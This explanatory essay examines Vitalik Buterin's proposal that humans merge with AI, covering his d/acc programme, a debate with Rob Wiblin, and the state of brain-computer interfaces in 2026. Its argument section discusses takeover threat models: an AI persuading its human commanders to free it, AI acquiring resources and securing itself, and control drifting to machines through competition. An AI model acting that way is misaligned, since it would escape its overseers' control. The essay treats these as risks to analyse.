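# Whether merging with AI preserves what human primacy was meant to protect

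## Buterin's case for merging and what it is meant to protect

Merging with AI is the proposal that humans should join their minds to AI systems so closely that person and machine make decisions as one, instead of building AIs that think and act without them. Vitalik Buterin, who created the blockchain Ethereum, is one of its better-known advocates. In late November 2023 he published "My techno-optimism", an essay of roughly 10,000 words that Fortune (2023) described as a response to a similarly titled manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Most of the essay concerns technologies people can use to protect themselves. In a short passage near the end, headed "A happy path: merge with the AIs?", Buterin suggests that humans may have to change themselves to keep a say over the future. But if they can stay in charge only by becoming something else, they might lose whatever made staying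 in charge worthwhile.

Buterin calls his wider programme d/acc. The "acc" stands for acceleration, and the "d" for defence, decentralization, democracy and differential. He wants to speed up technologies that make it easier to protect people than to attack them, and he prefers those that need no strong central authority to run. His examples include air filtration and quick open-source vaccines against pandemics, cryptography and secure hardware against hackers, and crowd-checking systems such as Twitter's Community Notes against falsehoods. He also argues that free and open forms of government tend to do well where defence is easy, as in Switzerland, which is protected by its mountains. The name plays on "effective accelerationism", or e/acc, a movement that wants faster progress in almost all technology. Buterin shares much of its enthusiasm but thinks the direction of progress matters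 as well as the speed.

### Two roads he turns down

Buterin admits that AI fits badly into this scheme. Vaccines and air filters don't protect against a machine that can outthink its makers. He regards AI as "a new type of mind" and compares its arrival with humans surpassing monkeys. He worries about superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, and considers two other ways of living with it before he turns to merging.

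Many people who fear AI want only one body, such as a proposed multinational consortium called MAGIC, to develop its most advanced forms. Buterin replies that such a body would have a natural path to becoming a world government, and that people do not trust any candidate for that role. As evidence, he cites nine polls he ran on social media, which asked whether people would rather see a single group monopolize highly advanced AI or see everyone wait ten years for it. Delay won all nine, seven of them by at least two to one. Buterin acknowledges that the samples were small, and his respondents are presumably not representative of humanity, so the polls are good evidence of how people interested in technology feel but weak evidence of wider opinion.

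Opponents of the single body favour what Buterin calls "polytheistic AI", in which many people and companies develop many AIs and none grows far stronger than the others. Buterin's doubts about this come from Ethereum, whose community has tried for years to keep any one piece of software from running more than half the network. It brought the share of the leading program, Prysm, from above 70% to under 45%, but only by deliberate effort. Among AIs that improve themselves, he expects the strongest to pull ahead fast, leaving nobody able to restore the balance. Even if a balance among superintelligent AIs did hold, humans would have no influence in it.

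### The argument for merging

Buterin's case for merging starts from the claim that somebody will build superintelligence. He thinks that only a world government able to detect and stop every small group with laptops and graphics chips could prevent it, and he does not want that government. He gives this claim less support than it needs. Earlier in the same essay, he wonders whether an outright ban on the most advanced AI research might be more popular than licensing, which would be pointless to consider if no ban short of tyranny could work. Whether he is right depends largely on how much hardware superintelligence requires. If it takes enormous data centres, a few governments could agree to forgo it without policing anybody's laptop.

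He next argues that if a superintelligent AI thought a thousand times faster than a person, no number of people operating their tools by hand could compete with it.

Perhaps humans would not need to merge with AI if the AI were friendly. Buterin asked people for any depiction, in fiction or elsewhere, of a future with superintelligent AI that they would want to live in. By far the most common answer was the Culture, the interstellar civilization in Iain Banks's novels. AIs called Minds run everything there, and most humans live in comfort for around 400 years and then choose to die. Buterin objects that the humans who seem to do important things in these stories nearly always turn out to be agents of a Mind. A machine could do almost anything they attempt better, and a climber who wants real danger has to order the Mind not to catch him. Buterin concedes that perhaps only a few people feel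 a strong enough need to be needed that they would give up these comforts, but still concludes that a friendly world under superintelligent AI has hardly any place for humans except as pets.

In other science fiction, such as *Star Trek*, ordinary humans command very clever machines. Buterin thinks this arrangement could last only as a brief transition, for two reasons. First, a commander who is much less intelligent than the machine and has less information can be talked out of control. He asks readers to imagine being legally the slave of an eight-year-old child, and whether, given enough time to talk, they could persuade the child to sign a paper setting them free. He has not run the experiment, but his instinct is a strong yes. Second, he argues that civilizations where humans let machines lead would outperform those where humans insist on control, so control would pass to the machines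 even if none tried to seize it.

The child analogy works because the slave wants to be free, but an AI might have no goal that human orders obstruct. Buterin addresses this earlier in the essay with instrumental convergence, the idea that nearly any goal gives an AI reason to acquire resources and secure its own safety. Human commanders stand in the way of both. He calls the argument speculative but says it has survived more than a decade of scrutiny. The competition argument doesn't depend on instrumental convergence. Even if the machines were obedient, humans would hand over their decisions, one firm or army at a time, because those who refused would fall behind. The argument does require rivals. If every government had agreed to keep people in command, and each could check on the others, the pressure to hand over decisions would be much weaker.

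Buterin concludes that if humans cannot stop superintelligence, outrun it, live well under it or command it without changing themselves, human and machine thinking must be joined. He begins with image generators. The best-known ones in 2023 took one instruction and did the rest alone, but he prefers programs like Photoshop's generative fill, in which artist and AI pass a draft back and forth. He also likes the Open Agency Architecture, a proposal to split an AI "mind" into separate components for making plans, carrying them out and interpreting the outside world, with diverse human feedback in between. He says nearly everyone could approve of this much.

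The next, more radical step is the brain-computer interface (BCI), a device that reads signals from the brain, writes signals to it, or both, and is used mainly in medicine so far. Buterin expects BCIs to shorten the exchange between human and machine from seconds to milliseconds, and to reduce the effort of having a computer gather facts, give suggestions or execute a plan. Biology offers ways to improve the brain itself. A further step may be uploading, or running a person's mind on a computer. Buterin thinks this would also help the defensive side of his programme, because uploaded people could protect themselves by making backups.

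Cutting the delay from seconds to milliseconds would make communication between brain and computer about a thousand times faster, which matches the speed advantage Buterin attributes to superintelligent AI. But a brain-computer interface speeds up only the communication, not the brain's own thinking. If Buterin is right about how fast AI will be, an implant alone is not enough, and by his argument people would need to go on to the later stages of merging, which he concedes "get weird".

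Buterin gives two further reasons for this approach. If humans give feedback at every step of a decision, there is less reason to hand the high-level planning to the AI, so the AI is less likely to act on its own against human values. The second reason is tactical, in that d/acc gives developers something they can build and sell, while AI safety campaigners mostly tell them to stop.

Buterin acknowledges that people worry such changes are irreversible and may give powerful people still more advantages. A device that reads and writes to the mind also has its own dangers. He would therefore like a security-minded open-source movement to take the lead, ahead of closed corporations and venture capital funds. He adds that superintelligent AIs operating independently of humans would make all of these problems worse, and that a divide between enhanced and unenhanced people already exists, since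 not everybody can use ChatGPT. Most of this concerns unequal power and does little about irreversibility, because being able to inspect an implant's open design doesn't let its owner undo the implant's effects.

### Four things at stake

"Human primacy" here means that humans, rather than AIs acting independently of them, have the deciding influence over the future. In the essay, Buterin writes of a future in which human beings "actually retain meaningful agency over the world", and does not use the phrase "human primacy" himself. He also does not list what this condition is good for, but his fears and hopes suggest four separate goods.

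The most obvious thing Buterin wants merging to protect is human survival. He argues that a pandemic, a nuclear war or the worst climate change would leave pockets of civilization that could rebuild, whereas a superintelligent AI that turned against humanity "may well leave no survivors". In a 2024 interview with Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, an organization that gives advice on careers with social impact, Buterin put the probability of a terrible outcome from AI, such as extinction, at 8% or 9%, slightly down from 10% the year before. By that estimate humanity will probably survive, so much of the case for merging has to rest on what kind of life people would have.

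The humans of the Culture are safe, healthy and amused, but Buterin does not want their future because they lack agency and decide nothing important. A life with agency could be harder than theirs, and he seems willing to accept that.

Buterin is less explicit about human values. His essay closes by defending humanity as "the brightest star", the one thing known in the universe that at least sometimes makes an earnest effort to care about the good and adjusts its behaviour accordingly. He contrasts humans with cats, which will not give up mice on ethical principle, and with the Sun, which will unthinkingly make the Earth too hot for life in about a billion years. This is his reason for wanting humans to spread and flourish, but he does not say that merging might put human values at risk. Counting them among the goods he wants to protect therefore goes a small step beyond his text. If humans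 deserve the leading part because they try to care about the good, then future rulers who had given up trying would not deserve it, whatever their ancestry.

The remaining good is dispersed power. Buterin quotes a Chinese proverb, "the sky is high, the emperor is far away", to make the point that even a despotic empire has pockets of freedom because its ruler's reach and attention are limited. He fears that AI will remove those limits. If OpenAI could serve over a hundred million customers with 500 employees, similar techniques might let a political elite of 500, or a board of five, tightly control a country. Dictators have always needed people to carry out their orders, and those people have sometimes refused, but an army of robots would not refuse. Such a regime might last forever. This fear is about the humans who control AI, so it would remain even if every AI did exactly what its owner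 wanted.

The four goods often occur together, but a society can keep some and lose others. Imagine a town of ten thousand people a century from now, all merged with AI. Everyone is alive and well. The residents own the hardware in their heads, no company or ministry can access it, and they run their own lives and govern the town by vote. Over the decades, most of them have voluntarily accepted a small adjustment that dulls their distress about strangers in trouble, because that distress interfered with their work. When a river floods the next valley, they now note the water level and carry on. The town has kept survival, agency and dispersed power, but someone who checked only who was in charge would miss that it has lost the concern for others that Buterin admires in human beings.

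### Wiblin's doubts

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Buterin argued that because humans improve slowly and AIs quickly, AIs will overtake humans and pull far ahead. He said superintelligence will then run the world because it is so much more powerful than ordinary intelligence, and the only open question is whether it will be AI or human superintelligence. In his view, people who want to keep their agency should choose the human kind. He added that he could be "totally wrong" about what the path looks like, and that people should probably explore ten different paths at once.

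Wiblin suspected that merging was a vain hope. His simplest reason was that it would come too late to prevent dangerous AI with no human in it. He thought such AI might well arrive within five or ten years, and that BCIs would take longer.

His deeper objection was that he expected the human brain in a merged system to slow the AI down. He compared it to a bird built into a machine meant to fly from New York to London as fast as possible. Nobody would build such a machine, since an aeroplane is so much more powerful that the bird could only slow it down. Buterin's own argument from competition then counts against merging, because the pressure that makes businesses and states adopt AI would also make them drop the human part. Merging could work only if somebody banned AIs without humans in them and enforced the ban everywhere, which Wiblin called "a heavy lift".

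Buterin answered that intelligence differs from flight because flight is easy to specify and engineers can make progress on it with almost no social context. Success in the world often goes to people who are good at political games, and he cited the economist Robin Hanson's theory that human intelligence evolved largely under the pressure to deceive, detect deception and signal. Humans are therefore well prepared for complicated social settings. He also pointed out that AI development already builds on human intelligence, since developers train AI on terabytes of text and video that humans made.

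The reply about politics is the better one, but it holds only while machines remain worse at politics than people. The reply about training data shows that present AI owes its abilities to humans. It doesn't address Wiblin's objection, which was about living humans, because AI may not need them once it has learned from the data.

Buterin granted at once that competition might undo the human contribution in the longer run. He cited Hanson's book *The Age of Em*, which describes an economy of uploaded humans. Those willing to copy themselves come to dominate the population, and competition uses up all slack until the uploads live at subsistence level, in conditions Buterin compared to those of early 19th-century factory workers. He feared that the minds able to pay for their own computation might then be the ones that had become less and less conscious. He said his first instinct in such a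 world might be to board a spacecraft and leave at 99% of the speed of light. In his essay, Buterin gives competition as a reason why unenhanced humans cannot stay in command, but here he accepts that it could also work against enhanced ones.

He did not reply directly about the ban, but he had suggested earlier in the conversation that a large, well-funded industry would have an incentive to argue that AI fully separate from humans is the bad kind and that its own products are the good kind. If so, that industry might lobby for a ban. He did not claim that its lobbying would outweigh the influence of the companies that sell independent AI.

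Wiblin also questioned whether being a pet is so bad. He had enjoyed his childhood, when adults kept him safe and let him play while doing things he did not understand, and he could imagine getting used to something similar again. Buterin allowed that people differ on this, but said that many would rather live harshly as a lion than peacefully as a sheep, and that some people with tens of millions of dollars keep working. Wiblin thought such people get disproportionate news coverage, and that many others are content with a quiet life with their families. He suggested looking at polls, and Buterin agreed that more evidence about people's opinions would be interesting. Wiblin noted that Buterin's argument might hold even if only a minority feels as he does, since that minority would be the one to pursue the vision. This explains why some people would merge, but it is a poor reason for telling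 everyone else that they must.

### What Buterin has said since

The d/acc movement held a one-day summit in November 2024 with neurotechnology as one of its themes, and Buterin, Hanson and Dourado spoke in the final session, *d/acc closing panel* (2024). Two months later, Buterin published the essay "d/acc: one year later". The version on the news site ChainCatcher, *Vitalik's new article* (Buterin, 2025), describes three stages on the way to merging. For now, developers should build AI as tools and avoid highly autonomous agents. Later, virtual reality, electromyography (which reads the electrical activity of muscles) and BCIs should tighten the feedback between people and AI. Finally, superintelligence should emerge from closely integrating humans and machines. Buterin noted that the idea was not his own, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had published an essay called "The Merge" in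 2017.

In the follow-up essay, Buterin also wrote that he thought his earlier remarks on superintelligence were poorly connected to the defensive core of d/acc, and he tried to connect the two. He now argued that BCIs can link people's minds through a machine, and so help them communicate and cooperate as well as keep pace with AI. He restated the purpose of d/acc as a world that retains human agency, by which he meant both freedom from interference by other people, governments or superintelligent machines, and having the knowledge and resources to use that freedom.

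Buterin also addressed the objection about timing, which he called the most compelling criticism he had received. It holds that if general AI is three years away and superintelligence another three, speeding up good technologies is too slow, and governments must hold back the dangerous ones. He first proposed legal liability for users who do harm with AI, arguing that it would lead them to favour systems that keep responding to human intentions over systems that run by themselves. He was wary of rules based on the cost of training a model, citing the Chinese model DeepSeek v3, which he said had cost only $6 million to train. That figure also lends some support to his earlier claim that somebody will build superintelligence whatever governments do, since cheap projects are harder to detect, though a $6 million model is still far from a superintelligent one.

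A few days after the essay came out, he summed up his position in a post that CryptoSlate's *Vitalik Buterin warns we need decentralized defenses to handle AI risks* dates to 10 January: "AI done right is mecha suits for the human mind". A mecha is a giant robot that a human pilot wears or steers in Japanese comics. AI done wrong, he wrote, makes new forms of independent, self-replicating intelligent life, and doing only this risks "permanent human disempowerment". According to BlockTempo, he went on to name prediction markets as a way of building such suits for whole groups of people. These markets, which require no implants, pay participants for correct forecasts and could produce a quick and cheap imitation of a slow and expensive process of human judgement.

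He has kept to the same division since. CryptoRank connects the slogan with his later criticism of Web4.ai, which he placed on the wrong side of that division. MyToken's *Vitalik Buterin Criticizes Agentic AI, Calls for Editable Models and Neurotech Integration* counts him among those who want tools that keep humans tightly coupled to what a model does, through better editing, human checks or even feedback from neurotechnology. Both are second-hand reports from the cryptocurrency press. They are enough to show that he still favours coupling and is still interested in neurotechnology, but not how far he would now take either.

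Buterin's 2026 statements are more practical. In a March talk, *AI With Us, Not Without Us*, Buterin (2026) asked for AI that is "a bicycle for the mind", in contrast to a car in which the passenger falls asleep. He wanted people to be able to correct an AI continuously while it works and to limit what it may do without their confirmation. He also warned that a few models trained on much the same data could push the whole world in one direction, a new form of his old fear of concentrated power. He did not mention implants, uploading or merging. In May, Buterin, Dew and Pande (2026), in *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era*, discussed "sanctuary technology", systems that provide safety and coordination without taking away freedom. They also discussed the risk of relying too much on automation and the growing importance of thinking for oneself. Merging is not among the themes the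 publisher lists.

Buterin's aim has hardly changed in these years, and he has not withdrawn the proposal to merge. He now emphasizes the first stages of merging rather than the last, and he has added liability law to a programme that was mostly about things to build. He didn't mention uploading in a talk on civic technology, but that is weak evidence that he has changed his mind. A more important change may be in what he means by agency. In 2023 he wanted humans to have a say over the future path of the world, which only a superintelligent human could have in the presence of superintelligent AI. In his March 2026 talk, he describes people who want a role and want their actions to matter to the people and things they care about. Someone with a useful job and a good AI tool could have that kind of agency without an implant, even in a world whose course the machines decide, though by the 2023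 standard that person would be a pet.

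## Kinds of merging and what each can do in 2026

People use "merging" for every technology on Buterin's path, from image-editing software to uploaded minds. These technologies differ in what passes between brain and machine, and in whether someone who regrets the change can undo it.

| Kind of merging | What passes between person and machine | State in 2026 | Can the person undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
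| AI tools with frequent human input | Words, pictures and clicks | Everyday use | Yes, though unused skills may fade |
| Constant coupling through wearables and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks by themselves) | Sound, video, body signals and instructions, all day | Early products | Mostly, though dependence may remain |
| BCIs that read | Brain signals go out, and answers come back through eyes and ears | Human trials, nearly all in people with paralysis | Surgeons can remove an implant, at some risk |
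| BCIs that also write | Signals go both ways | Simple touch and sight | The device comes out, but changes in the brain may stay |
| Uploading | A copy of the whole mind | No human case | Probably not, if scanning destroys the brain |

A person who consults a chatbot all day has not obviously changed. *AI as IA* (Erler and Müller, 2025) points out that a calculator gives its owner the right answer without making her better at arithmetic, and so separates mere tools from enhancements, which alter how a person functions. Wearables blur this distinction. In *Humanity's Next Leap*, an early 2024 essay in Hyperdimensional, the AI policy writer Dean Ball described how the chip in his earphones sampled the noise around him dozens of times a second and softened it before he heard it. Software partly shaped what he perceived without any surgery.

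Merging serves Buterin's purpose only if person and machine reach decisions together. A tool can meet that standard while its user keeps directing it, but not once the user hands over the whole task.

Biological enhancement is a separate route, because it adds no AI to the mind. Possible methods include drugs, genetic changes and extra brain tissue. *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids* (Kitamura, 2025) models the last of these, using organoids, which are small pieces of tissue grown from stem cells. In the model, a natural brain has a processing capacity Φ_H, an attached organoid raises it to Φ_H + ΔΦ, and ΔΦ can grow without limit if the engineering is good enough. The model's results depend mostly on that last assumption, and Kitamura offers no experiment to support it. People with such brains might supervise AI better,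 but the AI would still be a separate mind.

### How an implant reads the brain

A neuron signals by firing a spike, an electrical pulse that lasts about a thousandth of a second. A nearby electrode can detect it. Silverman explains in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that a surgeon places Neuralink's implant in the skull and a robot inserts flexible threads of electrodes into the brain. Synchron, a rival company, avoids open brain surgery by sending a mesh of electrodes through the jugular vein to a blood vessel beside the motor cortex, the area that controls movement.

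*Superintelligence, Superintimate* (2026), an essay on the website of MIT's college of computing, opens with a plot of many neurons firing and notes that meaning emerges only from their activity as a group. The device therefore counts the spikes at each electrode over short windows, perhaps 20 milliseconds long, producing a list of numbers, x.

A program called a decoder turns the list x into a command. To train it, researchers ask the user to attempt known movements, such as pushing a hand to the left, and record x during each attempt. For a cursor, the simplest decoder is linear, v = Wx + b, where v is the cursor's speed and direction, and researchers fit W and b to the recorded examples. Newer decoders use neural networks but learn from the same kind of paired examples.

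To produce text, the decoder estimates how well the signals fit each letter or speech sound, and a language model estimates how likely each sentence is in ordinary English. The system then picks the sentence s that maximizes P(x | s) × P(s), where P(x | s) is the probability of seeing signals x if the person meant s, and P(s) is the language model's estimate for that sentence. The language model corrects many errors, so a little of the user's text is the software's guess.

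The electrodes usually sit in a brain area that controls movement, and the decoder recognizes only the kinds of attempts researchers trained it on, so these devices can't read thoughts in general.

### The best human results

The most carefully described typing result comes from BrainGate, a long-running academic consortium. Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis* (2026) describes two people who typed at home by attempting finger movements as if at a keyboard. They could calibrate the system with as few as 30 sentences. One reached 110 characters, or 22 words, a minute, with errors in 1.6% of words. Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts* adds that this participant had a spinal cord injury and could still speak. The other, who had lost the ability to speak to amyotrophic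 lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles, typed more slowly. An earlier BrainGate system that decoded imagined handwriting had reached 90 characters a minute, so speed has increased only modestly over several years.

Decoding attempted speech is faster. In 2024, Nicholas Card and colleagues at the University of California, Davis reported that a man with ALS had communicated at about 32 words a minute, using a vocabulary of 125,000 words. After training, the system decoded 97.5% of the words correctly and maintained that accuracy over eight months. Inner speech, in which the person only imagines the words, is harder to decode. Erin Kunz and colleagues at Stanford reported in 2025 that they had done it in people with paralysis, using a vocabulary of the same size, but even in the best case about a quarter of the words were wrong. With that many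 errors, inner speech would be a poor way to give an AI instructions.

Engineers measure cursor control by how much information the user's choices carry per second. A common formula is B = log₂(N − 1) × (correct choices − wrong choices) ÷ seconds, where B is bits per second and N is the number of possible targets. On a grid of 35 by 35 squares, each correct choice carries about 10 bits, so 10 bits per second means one correct choice a second. Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant* gives 1.4 to 3.7 bits per second for three people in a 2017 Stanford study. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), which collects the company's own announcements, reports that several Neuralink users have reached 8 to 10 bits per second, the same range as an able-bodied person using a mouse. One of them, Nick, passed 10 in his first week.

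Neuralink users have also typed up to 40 words a minute by assigning letters to ten imagined fingers. Tesla Mag gives no error rate, so the figure is hard to compare with BrainGate's slower but better documented 22 words a minute. Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) reports that Neuralink is aiming for 140 words a minute, the pace of conversation, in a newer trial called VOICE.

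These are large gains for people who could otherwise barely communicate, but someone with working hands and a voice can already match or beat all of them.

### Why writing is much harder

A stimulating electrode passes current into the surrounding tissue and excites many neurons at once. It can produce a flash of light or a tingle in a finger because the brain has orderly maps of the visual field and the skin, so engineers can find the right spot to stimulate. Even such simple feedback helps. In 2021, Sharlene Flesher and colleagues at the University of Pittsburgh reported on a paralysed man who moved a robotic arm through an implant. When electrodes also gave him a sense of touch from the robotic hand, his median time for picking up and moving objects fell from about 21 seconds to about 10.

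Restoring sight has attracted more money. Dina (2026) reports in *Max Hodak’s brain-computer interface for ‘form vision’ raises $400m* that investors have valued Science Corporation at $3.5 billion, and that the new funds are meant to take its PRIMA device from Europe to the United States. However, PRIMA stimulates the retina, so the brain still has to interpret the image it receives from the eye.

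Nobody has mapped how the brain represents an idea such as a trade agreement or a mathematical proof. Such an idea presumably involves huge numbers of neurons scattered across the brain, in a pattern that differs from person to person. A device that writes ideas into the brain would also be harder to train than one that reads from it. Researchers train a reading device by asking the person for a particular letter, so they know the correct output. To check whether they had written a complex idea into someone's brain, they would have to ask the person what arrived, and the person might not notice a mistake.

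For now, BCI users read AI answers on a screen. This is reasonably fast, since most adults read more than 200 words a minute, which is faster than people usually speak. An implant that reads brain signals therefore speeds up only the user's side of the exchange, and the brain's own pace of thought is a further limit.

Uploading would require knowing how to record and reproduce the whole pattern. In 2024, scientists published a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, but a wiring diagram is not a running mind. The fly's brain has about 140,000 neurons, while a human brain has about 86 billion.

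### The companies

Neuralink is the best-known maker of implanted brain-computer interfaces (BCIs). It had 21 participants at the end of January 2026 and more than 30 by 25 November. That day, it announced that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had allowed it to start LINK, a trial in people with ALS. Neuralink calls LINK the first pivotal trial of an implanted BCI in the United States. A pivotal trial is meant to supply the main evidence for selling a device, and the implant remains experimental. In its first user, Noland Arbaugh, some of the implant's threads pulled back from the brain within weeks of the operation, and Neuralink had to change how it processed the remaining signals. Tesla Mag reports that the signal improved in 18 of the next 20 participants after the company made changes, and that Neuralink says it has seen no serious harm from the device. PL Neuro's *BCI Funding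 Index* (2026) reports that Neuralink has raised $1.24 billion over five rounds.

Synchron has had a worse year. Ten people in the United States and Australia tried its first device, the Stentrode, and learned to send messages, shop and bank online with it. Investors valued the company at almost $1 billion when it raised $200 million in 2025. But according to *Имплант для управления компьютером силой мысли не прошёл первые испытания* (2026), a report on the Russian technology site iXBT, Synchron stopped recruiting for trials of the device's second version after poor results in the first patients. The company blames a cable between the implant and its electronics and says that nobody was in danger. It plans to redesign the whole system before continuing, and will still need a larger trial after that.

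Paradromics is prioritizing data rate. The company says on its website that its implant, Connexus, carried more than 200 bits per second with a delay of 56 milliseconds. That figure comes from animals and measures what the hardware can carry, not what a person can express, so it isn't comparable to Neuralink's 10. The first person to receive Connexus for long-term use, a Michigan woman with motor neuron disease, had her operation in June 2026. Paradromics (2026) announced that by October she was speaking through a synthesized voice, sending texts and making phone calls, but the announcement gives no speed or error rate. Paradromics has also said that the same platform will later power "direct AI interaction".

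Merge Labs, which Sam Altman of OpenAI helped found, has demonstrated the least. Inc. Russia reports that Merge Labs wants to reach billions of neurons with molecules and ultrasound instead of electrodes, to restore lost functions and extend healthy ones with AI. OpenAI will supply it with AI models for research. UNIAN's *Творець ChatGPT зайнявся розробкою технології об'єднання мозку людини з ШІ* puts OpenAI's investment at $250 million and Merge Labs' value at $850 million. UNIAN also names Bain Capital and the games executive Gabe Newell as investors, so $250 million may be the size of the whole round.

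Fierce Biotech's *Epia Neuro launches with BCI device to help stroke patients* (2026) reports that China's medical regulator approved a system from the Shanghai company Neuracle that restores some hand movement after spinal cord injury. The article calls this the world's first commercial approval.

### Restoring function and enhancing healthy people

Controlled trials can show that a BCI restores function. Kandu's *BCI Study Published in Stroke* (2026) describes a randomized trial of a headset that detects a stroke patient's attempt to move a weak hand and then moves the hand for them. Of the 62 participants, whose strokes had occurred years earlier on average, 37 used the headset at home for 12 weeks and 25 did ordinary exercises. The headset group improved by 4.5 points more on a standard 66-point scale of arm function. This is a company's account of its own product, although a peer-reviewed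 journal published the study. The headset needs no surgery and comes off in a second, but the treatment works by leaving a lasting change in the brain, which taking off the headset doesn't undo.

Erler and Müller define enhancement as improving someone beyond what is normal, or giving them an ability that normal people lack. A paralysed person who moves a cursor by thought meets this definition, and they call such cases therapeutic enhancements. But the AI race that worries Buterin is about judgement, planning and invention, and a healthy person who replaces a mouse with an implant gets no better at those.

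No trial appears to have shown that a BCI improves the general thinking of healthy people. The implant trials could not have shown it, since they admit people with severe disabilities and measure communication, control and safety. *Ethical considerations for the use of brain–computer interfaces for cognitive enhancement* (Gordon and Seth, 2024) treats implants for enhancement as a future possibility. Healthy people can already buy headsets that read brain waves through the scalp. The company BrainCo has promoted one for training attention, and some Chinese schools have tried it. Erler and Müller note that researchers doubt whether such devices measure attention reliably. Pupils might also concentrate better simply because they know someone is watching.

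Better hardware may not change this as much as enthusiasts expect. In *Read-Only Brain Computer Interfaces (BCI) will have little use for real-time creative work*, Strasser argues that no implant will turn a thought directly into a finished picture or sentence, even with ideal electrodes and decoding. He had long assumed that his mental imagery was rich enough to read off, but came to question it. He labels the essay speculative, and it rests on one artist's reasoning about his own mind. Still, his point will be familiar to anyone who has had an essay seem finished in their head and then found it hard to write down. If much of the thinking happens during the writing, getting words out of the brain faster saves less time than it seems to.

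### Who wants people to merge

Altman made an early case for merging in his 2017 post "The Merge", where he wrote that humans could either be the "biological bootloader for digital intelligence", meaning the small program that starts a computer and then gives way to a larger one, or work out what a successful merge looks like. His idea of merging is broad. The Nation's *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, which rejects the project, recalls that he thought it might begin with a close friendship with a chatbot, and that he told *The New Yorker* in 2016 that the "full-on-crazy version" was uploading, which he would love. UNIAN reports that he would not have anything implanted in his own head, but would like to think a question and have ChatGPT answer. He also runs a company that builds the AI from which merging is supposed to save people, and helped found another that hopes to sell a way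 to merge. These interests don't make him wrong, but they are a reason to want evidence from someone else.

Elon Musk's argument for Neuralink, which he founded in 2016, is close to Buterin's. Erler and Müller observe that it remains unclear exactly how merging would make people so much more intelligent. Arbaugh's implant lets him move a cursor, which he can use to open a chatbot, as other people do by hand. Yet Vance, in *The Merge*, a profile of Arbaugh for LIFE, presents him as the start of this new era, with AI fused into his brain.

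Ball has a less demanding kind of merging in mind. He expects a spectrum of changes and thinks devices outside the skull may be enough. AI is good at finding meaning in crude signals, so it might eventually use a cheap sensor in an earphone to infer what the wearer wants, including knowledge the wearer could not put into words. He warns that humans "may well lose our primacy if we do not try", but admits he has no idea whether any of this would let them keep pace. He also allows that a better user interface might be all that people need. If so, Ball's merge is close to being just good software. That is easy to support and already on its way, but it is hard to see how it would answer Buterin's worry about minds a thousand times faster than ours.

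The most recent and most ambitious of these arguments is *Phase Lock* (Pugnet, 2026), a manifesto published in October. Pugnet starts from what he calls the bandwidth problem, which is that AI grows more capable while people still direct it through keyboards and clicks. He contrasts "alignment-by-control", which restrains AI from outside, with "alignment-by-integration", which connects human values and intentions to the machine directly. He thinks control may work for a few years, but that only integration will last and that humans have a brief window to set its terms.

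Pugnet's manifesto proposes three uses for BCIs. The brain would serve as a blueprint for a well-behaved AI, brain recordings would teach AI what people want, and a faster connection would keep people involved. Only the third requires living humans to keep taking part. An AI that learned human values from brain recordings might treat people more kindly than one that didn't, but it could then run without them, and Buterin would count the people under it as pets. The first two uses could therefore succeed completely and still leave humans without the agency the manifesto is meant to preserve.

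### Could merging arrive in time?

Buterin's argument works only if many people become better at thinking in general before anyone builds a superintelligent AI that acts without them. A device that lets a few hundred paralysed people use computers would not be enough.

Neuralink's schedule is the easiest to estimate. unwire.hk's *Neuralink 腦機試驗獲批 首評估「漸凍症」患者長用操控電腦* (2026) reports that LINK participants should expect to commit about 24 months, and that the FDA may take 12 to 18 months to review a new kind of brain implant. If every participant had joined in November 2026 and Neuralink waited the full two years before applying, approval would come between late 2029 and mid-2030. Recruitment will push that date back, though the company might apply sooner using earlier results. This approval would cover people with severe paralysis who want to control a computer.

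According to UNIAN, Neuralink also plans to start implanting healthy people by 2030, so that they can operate computers and talk to chatbots faster than by speaking. Even if it keeps to that plan, the implant will only give them a faster way to enter text and commands. Merge Labs may need years or decades to produce anything for sale. Qian Tongxin (2026) reports in *成立半年融资近6亿元，超声脑机接口能否“弯道超车”* that Gestala, a Chinese company working with ultrasound, hopes to have its first device approved in the first half of 2028, but that device is for chronic pain. None of these companies has given a date for making healthy people generally more intelligent.

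Merging by implant will come too late if the fast forecasts for AI are right. The Nation notes that the heads of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all expect superintelligence within five years, or by the early 2030s at the latest. These executives have products to promote, and they may be wrong. But if they are right, the only forms of merging available in time will be AI tools and wearables, and Buterin himself thinks that people with tools could not keep control for long. In 2024 Wiblin guessed five to ten years, which leaves until 2034 at most. That is perhaps long enough for some healthy people to have reading implants, but probably not for anyone to have a device that writes complex ideas into the brain.

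Merging has a real chance if the slower forecasts are right. In a late 2023 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, the combined forecast of 2,778 AI researchers was a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. Superintelligence could come later still, though AI has improved a great deal since the survey. Two decades would allow time to develop and test several generations of implants. But past progress suggests caution. The best cursor rate rose from 3.7 to about 10 bits per second between 2017 and 2026. If it kept growing at the same percentage rate, it would reach roughly 100 by 2047, which is much faster than a mouse but very slow for a computer. Two data points make a weak trend, and new hardware could easily beat it, but Musk's prediction that rates would soon exceed the record by orders of magnitude has yet to come true.

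AI might speed up the work. It already helps to decode brain signals, and a much better AI could design better electrodes or find the brain's code for complex ideas. But it could not shorten the time needed to observe an implant's long-term effects on the brain. Doctors will follow Paradromics's first participant for six years. If solving the remaining problems took something close to superintelligence, people would be relying on the independent AI that merging was supposed to come before.

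Even an early start helps little if AI improves exponentially. Kitamura assumes that AI's ability grows as Φ_AI(t) = Φ_AI(0)e^(kt). It passes a human of fixed capacity C at t = ln(C/Φ_AI(0))/k, so doubling C delays that moment by ln 2/k, which is the time AI takes to double its ability. If AI's ability doubled every year, an implant that doubled everyone's capacity would keep people ahead for one more year. To stay level, people would have to keep doubling their abilities as fast as AI does, or governments would have to slow AI down.

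## Who makes the decisions when a human and an AI work as one

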